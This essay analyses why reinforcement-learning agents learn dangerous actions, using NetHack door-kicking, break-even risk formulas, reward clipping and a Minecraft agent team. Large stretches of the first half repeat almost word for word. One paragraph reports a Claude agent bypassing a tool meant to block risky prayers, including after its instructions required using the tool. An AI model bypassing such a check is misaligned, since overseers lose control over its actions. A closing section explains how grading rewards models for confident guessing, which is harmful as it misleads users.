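# Why reinforcement learning agents learn costly and dangerous actions, and what this shows about their attitude to risk

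## The NetHack agents that learned to kick doors and search walls

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring actions more likely. The system doesn't need examples of correct behaviour. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs and robots, and companies now use it to refine language models.

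Reinforcement learning agents sometimes learn actions that can hurt them, such as a move in a game that loses health or occasionally ends the game immediately. If a dangerous action raises a program's average score under the rules its designers chose, the program would learn it even with no preference for risk. A program might instead learn the action because it is reckless, and then we would expect it to be reckless elsewhere. It matters which explanation is right because they lead to different predictions about what the program will do in a new setting.

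In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) trained programs to play the old dungeon game NetHack and were surprised to find that they had learned to kick in locked doors. A kick can injure or even kill the player's character. The same task required searching walls for hidden passages, which is safer but slow, and often takes many attempts in the same spot.

### The game

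NetHack appeared in 1987, and its developers still extend it. The player guides a hero, one turn at a time, through a dungeon drawn in letters and punctuation marks. To win, the hero must go down more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor, climb back out and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascending, and many of them need years to do it once. The game generates its levels at random, so a player almost never meets the same situation twice. Much of the map is out of sight, and some doors and corridors stay invisible until the hero searches for them. Death is permanent, so a player whose hero dies starts again from the top of a new dungeon. Players die of avoidable mistakes so often that they have an acronym, YASD, for "yet another stupid death".

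Küttler and colleagues built software that lets a learning program play NetHack without changes to its rules. An earlier interface, by other researchers, had removed locked doors, boulders and traps to make the game easier, so no program using it could have learned to kick in a door.

The agent is the program that plays the game. At each step it receives the visible part of the map and the hero's condition (health, hunger, position and so on), then chooses one action. Its policy, the rule for choosing an action from what it observes, is a neural network with a form of memory. The network takes in the whole map and a close-up of the nine-by-nine area around the hero. The full game offers 93 actions, but for these experiments Küttler and colleagues used a short list that included kicking and searching.

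### How the agents trained

The researchers defined seven tasks, and the report of kicking comes from the one in which the agent must find the staircase down to the next level. Often there is no clear path to it. A locked door or a boulder may block the way, or part of the route may be hidden.

The reward is the number the agent receives after each step. In the staircase task, nearly all of it comes in a single step, as 100 points for reaching the stairs. An episode is one run of the task, and it terminates when the hero reaches the stairs, dies or runs out of time. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

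Most learning algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay. If γ stands for the discount factor and r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards of successive steps, the return from a given moment on is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Küttler and colleagues report a discount factor of 0.999 for the game's reward in one version of their agent. With that factor, 100 points that lie 250 steps away count for 100 × 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78 points. A factor of 0.99 would shrink the same reward to about 8 points, so the reward from a long detour to open up a route would count for little.

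The value of a situation is the return that the agent can expect from there onward. It depends on the policy as well as on the map. Suppose the hero stands in a room whose only exit is a locked door. For an agent that never kicks and never searches, the value of this situation is zero, because the hero will stay in the room until time runs out. Now take an agent whose policy gets the hero out and down to the stairs in 60% of such cases, after about 200 steps. The value is 0.6 × 100 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 49 points. (The 60% and the 200 steps are made up for illustration.)

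Agents of this kind learn by comparing outcomes with the network's estimates. Say the network estimates the value of standing in front of the locked door at 20 points. If a kick breaks the door and leads to a situation estimated at 49, the kick has turned out 29 points better than expected, and the algorithm makes kicking more likely in similar situations. If the hero instead kicks the wall beside the door and dies, no further reward can come, so the kick has turned out 20 points worse than expected and the algorithm makes it less likely. Over many such corrections, the network can learn to distinguish doors from walls, and its estimates also improve.

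The agent must try a kick before it can learn from the result. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. In the basic version of these agents, exploration happens by chance, because the policy gives each action a probability and early in training it picks even poor actions fairly often. Some runs added a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations.

The agents were trained with IMPALA, a method that DeepMind researchers published in 2018. Many actors each play their own copy of the game with a recent copy of the policy and send records of their play to a learner, which updates the network. The policy has usually changed slightly by the time a record arrives, so the learner weights each recorded action according to how likely the current policy would be to choose it. IMPALA's main advantage is speed, which these experiments needed because each run lasted one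 billion steps. On a laptop, the game alone ran at about 14,400 steps a second with random actions, so a billion steps would take about 19 hours, not counting time spent on learning. Staircase episodes lasted a few hundred steps on average, so a single run included millions of them.

Küttler and colleagues changed the seed, the number from which the game generates its dungeon, after every episode, so the agent faced a new level each time. They also trained some agents on a limited set of dungeons and tested them on 100 others. Agents that had trained on few dungeons did well on those and badly on the new ones, and the gap became small only when the training set reached about 1,000 dungeons. With a new level in every episode, an agent could gain very little from remembering where a particular door was, so whatever it learned about kicking had to work on doors it had never seen.

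### What Küttler and colleagues saw

Agents were trained for four characters: a human monk, a human tourist, a dwarvish valkyrie and an elven wizard. Over the last 1,000 episodes of training, the wizard reached the staircase 80.42% of the time, the monk 77.26%, the valkyrie 74.62% and the tourist 50.42%. The tourist also did poorly in the other tasks.

After reporting these figures, Küttler and colleagues write, "What surprised us is that agents learn to reliably kick in locked doors." They already knew that kicking was useful, since their description of the task lists kicking in locked doors among the things an agent must learn. They were surprised that agents managed to learn it because kicking is "a costly action to explore". The hero loses health when a kick goes wrong and may die if it lands on a wall, and an agent that does not yet know what a kick is for will kick many walls. The researchers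 drew no conclusion from their surprise about the agents' attitude to risk.

The paper states plainly that agents learned to kick, but its evidence that they learned to search is weaker. It says the agent "has to learn" to search reliably for hidden passages and secret doors, often by repeating the search action many times in a row, and sometimes at many places on the map, such as along all the walls of a room. Read strictly, this describes what the task demands. However, the sentence opens with "similarly", straight after the remark on kicking, which suggests that the researchers had watched agents search this way.

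The paper's appendix records one death that fits the worry about walls. It comes from another of the seven tasks, in which the reward was the increase in the game's own score. For each character, Küttler and colleagues list the five best of the last 1,000 episodes and what killed the hero in each. Monsters killed the wizard in four of its five best episodes. In the other, the wizard reached the eighth level of the dungeon with 972 points, and the listed cause of death is "kicking a wall". This was one of the agent's most successful games, near the end of a billion steps of training, so the training had not removed the danger. One death is not enough to show how common such accidents were.

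In their acknowledgements, Küttler and colleagues pay tribute to the 863,918,816 simulated heroes who had died for the project up to that point. The figure covers the whole project, so we can't tell from it how many died kicking, but it gives a fair idea of the scale of trial and error. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the game can learn that an action is deadly only by dying of it, usually many times, and each death uses only the researchers' computing time.

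### How far the evidence goes

Küttler and colleagues don't quantify "reliably". The paper and its appendix don't report how many times agents kicked, or how often a kick killed the hero in the staircase task. The appendix charts deaths from starvation, rotten food, traps, wands and four kinds of monster over the course of training, but not deaths from kicks. The researchers could have counted kicks without much difficulty, because they released a dashboard with their software that displays how often an agent takes each action.

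The success rates measure how often the hero reached the staircase, so they cannot replace that count. Many levels may need neither a kick nor a search, and the game occasionally places the stairs close to where the hero starts. To infer anything about kicking from the monk's 77.26%, we would need to know on what share of levels a locked door blocked every route, and how often the monk succeeded on those levels. The rates also count deaths and timeouts alike as failures, though the difference matters when the question is about danger.

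Küttler and colleagues also did not test whether the reward taught the agents to kick. The obvious test is to train a second group under a different reward, such as one that takes away points for lost health, and see whether they kick less. The researchers varied the size of the network, the number of dungeons in training and the curiosity bonus. Their seven tasks have different rewards, but the paper does not compare kicking across tasks. The claim that agents learn to kick in locked doors therefore comes from observing some trained agents, not from a controlled experiment. I see no reason to doubt it, but it cannot by itself establish why the agents kicked.

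## The NetHack agents that learned to kick doors and search walls

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a learning algorithm then makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The system doesn't need examples of correct behaviour. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and companies now use the method to refine language models.

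Systems that learn like this sometimes pick up actions that can hurt them, such as a move that reduces the program's health in a game or one that occasionally ends the game immediately. A program would learn such an action even with no liking for danger if the action raised its average score under the rules the designers chose. The program may instead be reckless, in which case we would expect it to take risks elsewhere too. The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions about what it will do in a new setting.

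In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) trained programs to play NetHack, an old dungeon game, and were surprised to find that the programs had learned to kick in locked doors. A kick can injure or even kill the player's character. The task also called for searching walls for hidden passages, which is slow and often takes many attempts in the same spot.

### The game

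NetHack came out in 1987, and its developers have extended it ever since. The player guides a hero, one turn at a time, through a dungeon drawn in letters and punctuation marks. To win, the hero must go down more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor, climb back out and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascending, and many need years to do it once. The game generates its levels at random, so a player almost never meets the same situation twice. When the hero dies, the player has to start again from the top of a new dungeon. Much of the map is out of sight, and some doors and corridors stay hidden until the hero searches for them. Players die from avoidable mistakes so often that they have an acronym for it, YASD, or "yet another stupid death".

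Küttler and colleagues built software that lets a learning program play NetHack with its rules unchanged. An earlier interface, by other researchers, had removed locked doors, boulders and traps to make the game easier, so no program using it could have learned to kick in a door.

The agent is the program that plays the game. At each step it receives the visible part of the map and the hero's condition (health, hunger, position and so on), then chooses one action. Its policy, the rule for choosing an action from what it observes, is a neural network with a form of memory. The network takes in the whole map and a close-up of the nine-by-nine grid of squares around the hero. The full game offers 93 actions, but for these experiments Küttler and colleagues reduced them to a short list that included kicking and searching.

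### How the agents trained

The researchers defined seven tasks, and the report of kicking comes from the one that is easiest to state, which is to find the staircase down to the next level. There is often no clear path to it. A locked door or a boulder may block the way, or part of the route may be hidden.

The reward is the number the agent receives after each step. In the staircase task, nearly all of the reward comes as 100 points for reaching the stairs. An episode is one run of the task, and it terminates when the hero reaches the stairs, dies or runs out of time. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

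Most learning algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay. If γ stands for the discount factor and r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards of successive steps, the return from a given moment on is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Küttler and colleagues report a discount factor of 0.999 for the game's reward in one version of their agent. At that setting, 100 points that lie 250 steps away count for 100 × 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78 points, when the agent chooses an action. A factor of 0.99 would shrink the same reward to about 8 points, which would give the agent little incentive to take a long detour to open up a route.

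The value of a situation is the return that the agent can expect from there onward. It depends on the policy as well as on the map. Suppose the hero stands in a room whose only exit is a locked door. For an agent that never kicks and never searches, the value of this situation is zero, because the hero will stay in the room until time runs out. Now take an agent whose policy gets the hero out and down to the stairs in 60% of such cases, after about 200 steps. The value is 0.6 × 100 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 49 points. (The 60% and the 200 steps are made up for illustration.)

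These agents learn by comparing outcomes with the network's estimates. Suppose the network estimates that standing in front of the locked door is worth 20 points, and a kick breaks the door and leads to a situation it estimates at 49. The kick turned out 29 points better than expected, so the algorithm makes kicking more likely in situations that look similar. If the hero instead kicks the wall beside the door and dies, no further reward can come. That kick turned out 20 points worse than expected, so the algorithm makes it less likely. Over many such corrections, the estimates improve and the network can learn to distinguish doors from walls.

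An agent can't learn to kick doors until it has tried a kick. Trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know is called exploration. The basic agents explore by chance, because the policy gives each action a probability and early in training even a poor action comes up fairly often. Some of the runs added a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations.

The training method was IMPALA, which DeepMind researchers had published in 2018. Many actors each play their own copy of the game with a recent copy of the policy and send records of their play to a learner, which updates the network. Because the policy has usually changed slightly by the time a record arrives, the learner weights each recorded action according to how likely the current policy would be to choose it. IMPALA's main advantage is speed, which these experiments needed because each run lasted one billion steps. On a laptop,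 the game alone ran at about 14,400 steps a second with random actions, so a billion steps would take about 19 hours, not counting learning time. Staircase episodes lasted a few hundred steps on average, so a single run contained millions of them.

Küttler and colleagues changed the seed, the number from which the game generates its dungeon, after every episode. The agent faced a new level each time, so it could gain very little from remembering where a particular door was, and whatever it learned about kicking had to work on doors it had never seen. To test the effect of this variety, they also trained some agents on a limited set of dungeons and then tried them on 100 others. Agents trained on few dungeons did well on those and badly on the new ones, and the gap became narrow only when the training set reached about 1,000 dungeons.

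### What Küttler and colleagues saw

The agents played four characters: a human monk, a human tourist, a dwarvish valkyrie and an elven wizard. Over the last 1,000 episodes of training, the wizard reached the staircase 80.42% of the time, the monk 77.26%, the valkyrie 74.62% and the tourist 50.42%. The tourist also did poorly in the other tasks.

Right after these figures, Küttler and colleagues write, "What surprised us is that agents learn to reliably kick in locked doors." They had known that kicking would be useful, and their description of the task lists kicking in locked doors among the things an agent must learn. They were surprised that agents learned to do it because kicking is "a costly action to explore". The hero loses health, and may even die, when a kick lands on a wall by accident, and an agent that does not yet know what kicking is for will kick many walls. They drew no conclusion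 about the agents' attitude to risk.

The paper states plainly that agents learned to kick, but its evidence that they learned to search is weaker. It says the agent "has to learn" to search reliably for hidden passages and secret doors, often by repeating the search action many times in a row, and sometimes at many places on the map, for instance along all the walls of a room. Read strictly, this describes what the task demands. However, the sentence opens with "similarly", straight after the remark on kicking, which suggests that the researchers had seen agents search too.

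The paper's appendix records one death that fits the worry about walls. It comes from another of the seven tasks, in which the reward was the increase in the game's own score. For each character, Küttler and colleagues list the five best of the last 1,000 episodes and what killed the hero in each. Monsters killed the wizard in four of its five. In the fifth, the wizard had reached the eighth level of the dungeon and scored 972 points, and the cause of death is "kicking a wall". This happened near the end of a billion steps of training, so the training had not removed the danger. One death doesn't show how common such accidents were.

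In their acknowledgements, Küttler and colleagues pay tribute to the 863,918,816 simulated heroes who had lost their lives for the project up to that point. The figure covers the whole project and doesn't show how many died kicking, but it gives a fair idea of the scale of trial and error. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the game can learn that an action is deadly only by dying from it, usually many times, and the researchers lose only computing time with each death.

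### How far the evidence goes

Küttler and colleagues do not quantify "reliably". The paper and its appendix contain no count of kicks and no figure for how often a kick killed the hero in the staircase task. Charts in the appendix show deaths over the course of training from starvation, rotten food, traps, wands and four kinds of monster, but not from kicks. The researchers could have counted kicks without much difficulty, because the dashboard they released with their software displays how often an agent takes each action.

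The success rates cannot replace that count, because they measure how often the hero reached the staircase. Many levels may need neither a kick nor a search, and the game occasionally places the stairs close to where the hero starts. To infer anything about kicking from the monk's 77.26%, we would need to know the share of levels on which a locked door blocked every route, and how often the monk succeeded on those levels. The rates also don't distinguish heroes who died from heroes who ran out of time, a difference that matters for judging danger.

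Küttler and colleagues also did not train a second group of agents under a different reward, say one that takes away points for lost health, to see whether they kicked less. That would be the obvious way to show that the reward taught the agents to kick. They varied the size of the network, the number of dungeons in training and the curiosity bonus. Their seven tasks have different rewards, but they do not compare kicking across tasks. The statement that agents learn to kick in locked doors is therefore an observation about some trained agents, not the result of a controlled experiment. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but it cannot by itself establish why the agents kicked.

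The closest available comparison is of fighting. In the score task, which rewards killing monsters, the monk finished at experience level 3.2 on average. In the scout task, which rewards uncovering new parts of the map, it finished at level 2.2, although it went about as deep into the dungeon. Heroes gain experience mainly by killing, so the scouting monk evidently fought less. Küttler and colleagues considered this sensible, reasoning that an agent that avoids monsters is less likely to die early. Their survival averages are mixed. Without the curiosity bonus, the monk lasted 838 turns in the scout task and 932 in the score task. With the bonus, it lasted 924 and 863. Across all four characters, with and without the bonus, the scouting agent lasted longer in five of the eight comparisons. Still, the amount of fighting changed with the reward while the training method stayed the same, which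 hints that a proper test might find the same for kicking.

### NetHack since 2020

In 2020, Küttler and colleagues proposed a strict standard for solving NetHack: ten wins in a row, on dungeons the agent has never seen, with a random character each time. They expected this to stay out of reach of machine learning for the foreseeable future. Reinforcement learning on the game has grown considerably since then. The agents in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) trained on 30 billion samples and kept improving throughout. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), the agents had the full set of actions and earned reward for exploring the map. The experimenters avoided the in-game score because an agent can raise it without limit by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes the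 full game as beyond modern reinforcement learning, though it cites only the 2020 paper in support.

Language models started with a different preparation because they learn from text, and people have written a great deal about NetHack. At first this helped them little. In BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* benchmark results, the best of the early models, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% on a scale where 100% means ascension.

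On 21 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the full game, playing a dwarvish valkyrie and ascending after 37,140 turns (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). This was its third attempt, and the first had come close. Hand-written programs had won before, including one in 2019 that predicted the game's random numbers. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, consider both kinds of victory narrow and partly due to lucky dungeons and easy characters. They are promoting a rival, a search system from their company Antithesis that finds a winning path in nearly 80% of dungeons within five minutes. Still, Astra's one win in three attempts is well short of ten wins in a row with random characters.

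Astra won using software it had written itself, notes it kept in files, and what Kenny calls an open book, which included the game's source code. It could therefore look up what a kick does before kicking anything, whereas the agents of 2020 could find out only by kicking. Prior knowledge does not guarantee good play, and Kenny points out that a model may explain a danger in NetHack perfectly well and then fail to act on that explanation.

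*Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 improved at NetHack by writing rules and tools for itself. Prayer in NetHack heals a hero who is in serious trouble and has not prayed recently, but it can be fatal at other times. The agent had a tool that blocked risky prayers. In an early game, with 3 of 18 health points left, it bypassed the tool, prayed and died with a score of 576. Its instructions were then changed to require praying only through the tool. At a later stage, it waited until the tool allowed a prayer, recovered fully and went on to score 25,822. But later versions of the agent sometimes bypassed the tool again and died praying.

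## Working out what a dangerous action costs and gains

Küttler and colleagues called kicking a costly action, but how seriously a kick harms the hero depends on what the hero hits and how healthy the hero is. How much a kick helps depends on whether there is another way to the stairs. The rules of NetHack and the reward for the staircase task are public, so we can work out much of this before considering the agents' attitude to risk.

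### What a search costs

A search covers the eight squares around the hero. NetHackWiki's *Search*, a page in an online encyclopaedia that players of the game write, gives the rule. For each hidden door within reach, the game draws a whole number from 0 to 6, and the door appears if the number is 0. At normal luck, one search therefore finds an adjacent hidden door with a chance of 1/7, or about 14%. The chance that ten searches all miss it is

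(6/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

or 21%. Finding a door takes seven searches on average, and the hero needs 20 to be 95% sure of finding one that is there. Players often search 22 times in one spot, which leaves a 3.4% chance of a miss.

The hero usually doesn't know where to search. In a room ten squares by four with no visible exit, the hero can search three possible door squares from most positions along a wall and four from a corner, so eight well-chosen spots cover the whole room. At 22 searches a spot, a complete search would take 176 turns plus the walking. The monk's staircase episodes lasted 252 turns on average, so this would take up most of a typical episode, though the hero will often find the door before finishing.

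Searching doesn't hurt the hero. Its main downside is that it takes time, during which the hero gets hungrier and monsters may turn up. Time also matters because the number of steps is limited and the discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

### What a kick costs

A human player has several ways through a locked door, such as a key, a lock pick or a wand. The agents could only move, search, kick and eat, so they had to kick the door or find another route.

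According to NetHackWiki's *rnl*, a page on the game's luck-weighted random numbers, the game draws a number from 0 to 34 for each kick at a door. The door opens if the number is below the average of the hero's strength, dexterity and constitution. With an average of 14 and normal luck, the chance is 14/35, or 40%. Such a hero needs 2.5 kicks on average, and five kicks in a row fail only 8% of the time. Monks and samurai add their dexterity to the average, so a monk with 14 in all three attributes succeeds with a chance of 28/35, or 80%. (The page's own worked example for a monk with 15 in each attribute uses a total of 20, but the formula gives 30.)

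Bad luck hurts searching much more than kicking. At a luck of −3, the chance that a search finds a hidden door drops from 14% to less than 0.3%, while the chance of kicking a door open drops only from 40% to about 32%. The agents could not observe their luck, so they had no direct way to tell when searching had become almost useless.

Apart from the noise, which can wake sleeping monsters, a well-aimed kick at a closed door is fairly safe. A kick that fails to open the door does not injure the hero's legs, according to NetHackWiki's *Door*. Some doors are booby-trapped and explode, but opening them by hand sets off the trap too.

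Most of the harm comes from hitting something else. NetHackWiki's *Kick (command)* describes the damage from kicking a wall as minor but gives no figure. The source code of NetHack 3.6, the version the agents played, sets it at a random 1 to 5 health points, or 1 to 3 if the hero's constitution is above 15. According to NetHackWiki's *Wounded legs*, kicking a wall, an object or empty space also has a one-in-three chance of wounding a leg for 6 to 10 turns.

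The risk of dying from one kick therefore depends on how much health the hero has left. A single kick at a wall can't kill a hero with more than 5 health points. If the damage ranges from 1 to 5, it kills a hero with 5 points left 20% of the time, a hero with 3 points left 60% of the time, and a hero with 1 point left every time. The agent observes the hero's health, so it could in principle learn to kick freely when the hero is healthy and hold back when the hero is badly hurt.

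Kicking a wall gains nothing unless the wall conceals a door, which the kick may reveal. An agent that can tell doors from walls therefore gets nearly all the benefit of kicking while avoiding most of the danger. NetHackWiki's page on doors calls kicking walls to find hidden doors very time-consuming and often dangerous, while its page on kicking suggests that, for a hero with low luck, this may be faster than searching. Both can be right, because a search tests several squares at once without injury but hardly ever succeeds at a luck of −3.

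### What the reward counts

Küttler and colleagues list only two terms in the reward for this task. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the stairs and loses 0.001 points whenever an action fails to advance the game's clock, for instance when the hero tries to walk into a wall. Kicking the same wall can take 5 health points from the hero, but the agent loses no points for the injury.

A kick probably also loses the agent 0.001 points, because the agent has to enter a direction before the hero kicks, and pressing the kick key does not advance the clock. This is too little to matter, since even an agent that wasted all of its 1,000 permitted steps this way would lose only one point.

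Lost health can still reduce the return indirectly. An injured hero is more likely to die in a fight on the way to the stairs. If an injury lowers the chance of getting there from 80% to 77%, it reduces the average return by 3 points, so the agent can learn to avoid it. But health is useful in this task only for reaching the stairs, so a hero who arrives with 1 health point earns the same 100 points as one who arrives unhurt.

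Death works the same way. Dying carries no deduction, so a hero that dies loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned. A hero with an 80% chance of reaching the stairs loses 80 points on average by dying, while one stuck in a sealed room loses nothing because it would have scored zero anyway.

### The break-even risk

A simple test for whether a dangerous action is worth taking uses four quantities. Let V be the chance of reaching the stairs without taking the action, and V′ the chance after taking it and surviving. Let d be the chance that the action kills the hero, and c the penalty for death, measured in units of the staircase reward, so that c = 1 means losing 100 points for dying. In the actual task, c is zero.

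Without the action, the agent can expect V. With the action, it survives with a chance of 1 − d and can then expect V′, and it dies with a chance of d and pays c. The action is worth taking if

(1 − d)V′ − dc > V

Collecting the terms in d on one side gives

d < (V′ − V) / (V′ + c)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the highest chance of death at which the action is still worth taking. Suppose the hero has a 30% chance of reaching the stairs by another route, and an 80% chance once it is through the door. With no penalty for death, the break-even risk is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. With c = 1 it falls to 0.5/1.8, or 27.8%, and with c = 9 to 0.5/9.8, or 5.1%.

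The alternative route matters as much as the penalty. The table keeps V′ at 80% and varies the chance of success without the action.

| Chance of success without the action (V) | No penalty for death (c = 0) | c = 1 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 44.4% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 62.5% | 27.8% | 5.1% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 1.0% |

In the top row the room is sealed, so without a penalty for death, any chance of survival makes the action worthwhile. In the bottom row an open corridor offers a good alternative, so the same agent with the same reward should refuse a 15% risk. An observer who saw the agent in only one kind of room would call it reckless or careful depending on the room.

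The formula assumes that the agent does not discount later rewards, that the hero never dies on the safe branch, and that a hero who survives the action faces no later risk of death. Later deaths change the result only if death carries a penalty, because V and V′ already count them as failures. Suppose the hero who stays put has a 20% chance of dying anyway, from hunger or a monster. The penalty then lowers the expected return of staying put by 0.2c, and the break-even risk becomes (V′ − V + 0.2c)/(V′ + c). For c = 9 in the 30% example, it rises from 5.1% to 23.5%. Even with a heavy penalty for death, a considerable risk can therefore be justified if waiting is dangerous too.

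The formula describes a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average return and not about how widely the returns spread. The staircase task has essentially two outcomes, 100 points or nothing, so any agent that prefers 100 to nothing should choose the action with the better chance of 100. If we ignore discounting and the tiny deduction for wasted actions, a risk-averse agent, which prefers less spread, should therefore kick the same doors as a risk-seeking agent, which prefers more. I think this is the main reason why we can learn so little about attitudes to risk from door-kicking in this task.

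A penalty for death adds a third outcome, and attitudes to spread could then make a difference.

### Applying the formula to a door

A hero keeps kicking a locked door until it opens. Each well-aimed kick succeeds 40% of the time. Suppose one kick in ten goes in the wrong direction and hits the wall, which does 1 to 5 points of damage to the hero. How likely is the hero to die before the door opens?

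With 12 health points at the start, the chance is about 0.3%. The hero would have to hit the wall at least three times before getting through, and even three hits usually leave it alive. With 3 health points, the chance is about 15%. (Both figures leave out monsters and any effect of a wounded leg.)

With V at 30% and V′ at 80%, the healthy hero should kick under all three penalties, since 0.3% is well below even the strictest limit of 5.1%. The injured hero should kick when c is 0 or 1, but not when c is 9. So a moderately skilled agent with a healthy hero would kick doors even if its designers had punished death nine times as heavily as they rewarded success. To find out whether the missing penalty affects behaviour, a researcher should look at heroes with very little health left.

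The 30% and 80% are illustrative, and Küttler and colleagues do not report the real figures. A researcher could estimate them by saving games in which a locked door blocks the shortest route. Running the trained agent from just beyond the door would give V′. For V, the researcher could use a second agent trained without kicking, which would have learned to look for other routes. Disabling the kick action in the first agent would not be enough, because an agent that relies on kicking may simply stand at the door.

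### How reward clipping changes the sums

The learning algorithm did not use the points exactly as the task gave them out. Küttler and colleagues first passed each reward r through the function

tanh(r/100)

which is almost a straight line for small rewards and levels off at 1 for large ones. Researchers often compress rewards like this because very large rewards can make training unstable. A reward of 10 becomes 0.0997, a reward of 100 becomes 0.76, and a reward of 1,000 becomes almost exactly 1. Ten times the staircase reward therefore counts for only about 1.3 times as much.

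Clipping can change which of two options the agent learns to prefer. Suppose one action brings 100 points for certain, and another brings either 200 points or nothing with equal chance. Both average 100 points. After clipping, the certain reward counts as 0.76, and the gamble counts as half of tanh(2), or 0.48. The agent would learn to take the certain 100 and would switch to the gamble only if the chance of winning rose above 79%. It is risk-neutral in terms of the clipped rewards, because it chooses the option with the higher average, but it would look risk-averse to someone who knew only the original points.

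The effect is reversed for losses. A certain loss of 100 counts as −0.76, while a 50% chance of losing 200 counts as −0.48 on average, so the agent would learn to gamble.

The function applies to each step separately, so one reward of 100 counts as 0.76, but ten rewards of 10 on successive steps count as 0.997 in total. When points come in small amounts, clipping therefore hardly changes the choice between a certain total and a gamble on a larger one. The agent appears risk-averse only when points come in large amounts.

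In the staircase task, clipping makes almost no difference. The reward at the stairs is always 100 points, which counts as 0.76 after clipping, so the value of every chance of success shrinks by the same proportion and the break-even risk stays the same. Clipping would matter a great deal if someone added a large penalty for death. A deduction of 900 points looks like c = 9, but after clipping it counts as almost exactly −1, compared with 0.76 for the stairs, so the effective value of c is 1/0.76, or about 1.3. In the 30% example, the agent would then accept a risk of death of up to 23.7%, when the designer had intended 5.1%. No single-step penalty, however large, could lower that limit below 23.7%.

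### What a death cost in Minecraft

In NetHack a death ends the game, but in Minecraft a player comes back to life, which makes the same kind of calculation very different. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that played this building and survival game together, each controlling one player by writing short programs. All four ran on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model. They started with nothing and defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths.

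That is a death every 2.7 minutes for the team, or about one every 11 minutes for each player. In NetHack, 605 deaths would mean 605 lost games. In Minecraft, a player who dies drops whatever it was carrying and returns to its bed. The items disappear after a while unless someone picks them up. So after a death, the player had to travel back, and the team sometimes lost the items.

Some deaths set the team back much more than others. One player burned to death while carrying twelve portions of blaze powder, an ingredient the team needed to reach the dragon, and the team took more than six hours to bring any of the powder home. Later another player drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, which open the way to the dragon. Two players told a nearby teammate exactly where the eyes were and the minute they would vanish, and the teammate collected them all with two and a half minutes to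 spare. That death set the team back very little, but without the rescue they would have had to gather the materials for the eyes again.

Some deaths were deliberate. At one point the dragon, which lives in a separate region called the End, got stuck. If every player left, the game would unload the region and reset the dragon. The quickest way out was to jump into the void and die, a shortcut human players also use. About seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four players jumped within six minutes.

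To cover such cases, the break-even formula needs another quantity. Let R be the chance of eventually succeeding after a death. Leaving aside any separate penalty, a dangerous action pays if

(1 − d)V′ + dR > V

As long as R is lower than V, the limit is

d < (V′ − V) / (V′ − R)

In the staircase task R is zero, which gives the earlier result for c = 0. Suppose instead that a death in Minecraft lowers the chance of victory only slightly, from 30% to 28%, and that a successful attack on the dragon would raise it to 80%. The attack would then be worthwhile at any risk of death below 96%. When the players jumped into the void, death improved their prospects (R was higher than V), so they had good reason to choose certain death.

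The instructions fit this account. They made defeating the dragon the only criterion of success, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and included no penalty for dying. The agents still tried to avoid deaths that set them back. The dragon killed them 69 times, and between attempts they wrote rules for one another, such as never to wait on the platform where players arrive.

Faldor and colleagues do not calculate how much time or material the agents lost in an average death, though someone could, because the server recorded every death and the researchers kept every program. They also give no figures for rewards. The agents received their goal as a written instruction, and the run does not show how earlier training had shaped the way Gemini 4 Argon deals with danger. It was also a single run, on the game's Easy difficulty. I would not compare the 605 deaths with the deaths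 of the NetHack agents as a measure of boldness, because the consequences of dying were so different.

### Guessing when only correct answers count

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that doesn't know the answer to a question and can either guess or say so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because developers test them in ways that reward guessing. Most of the widely used tests they reviewed give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. The paper compares a model taking such a test to a student who loses nothing by guessing in an exam.

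Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering brings p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than zero if

p > c / (1 + c)

The same break-even formula applies here, with V = 0 for declining to answer, V′ = 1 for a correct answer, and d as the chance of being wrong. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. With a penalty of c = 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with c = 3 and 90% with c = 9.

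For many years the SAT, an American university entrance exam, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. With c = 1/4 the threshold is 20%, the success rate of a blind guess. Blind guessing therefore gained a student nothing on average, but guessing became worthwhile on average if the student could rule out even one option.

Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing on open questions can raise a model's score even when almost every guess is wrong. Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 1,000 people the model knows nothing about. If the model names a random date each time, it will get about three right and 997 wrong, and score about 3 points more than a model that admits its ignorance every time. If it also lost a point for each error, it would score about −994.

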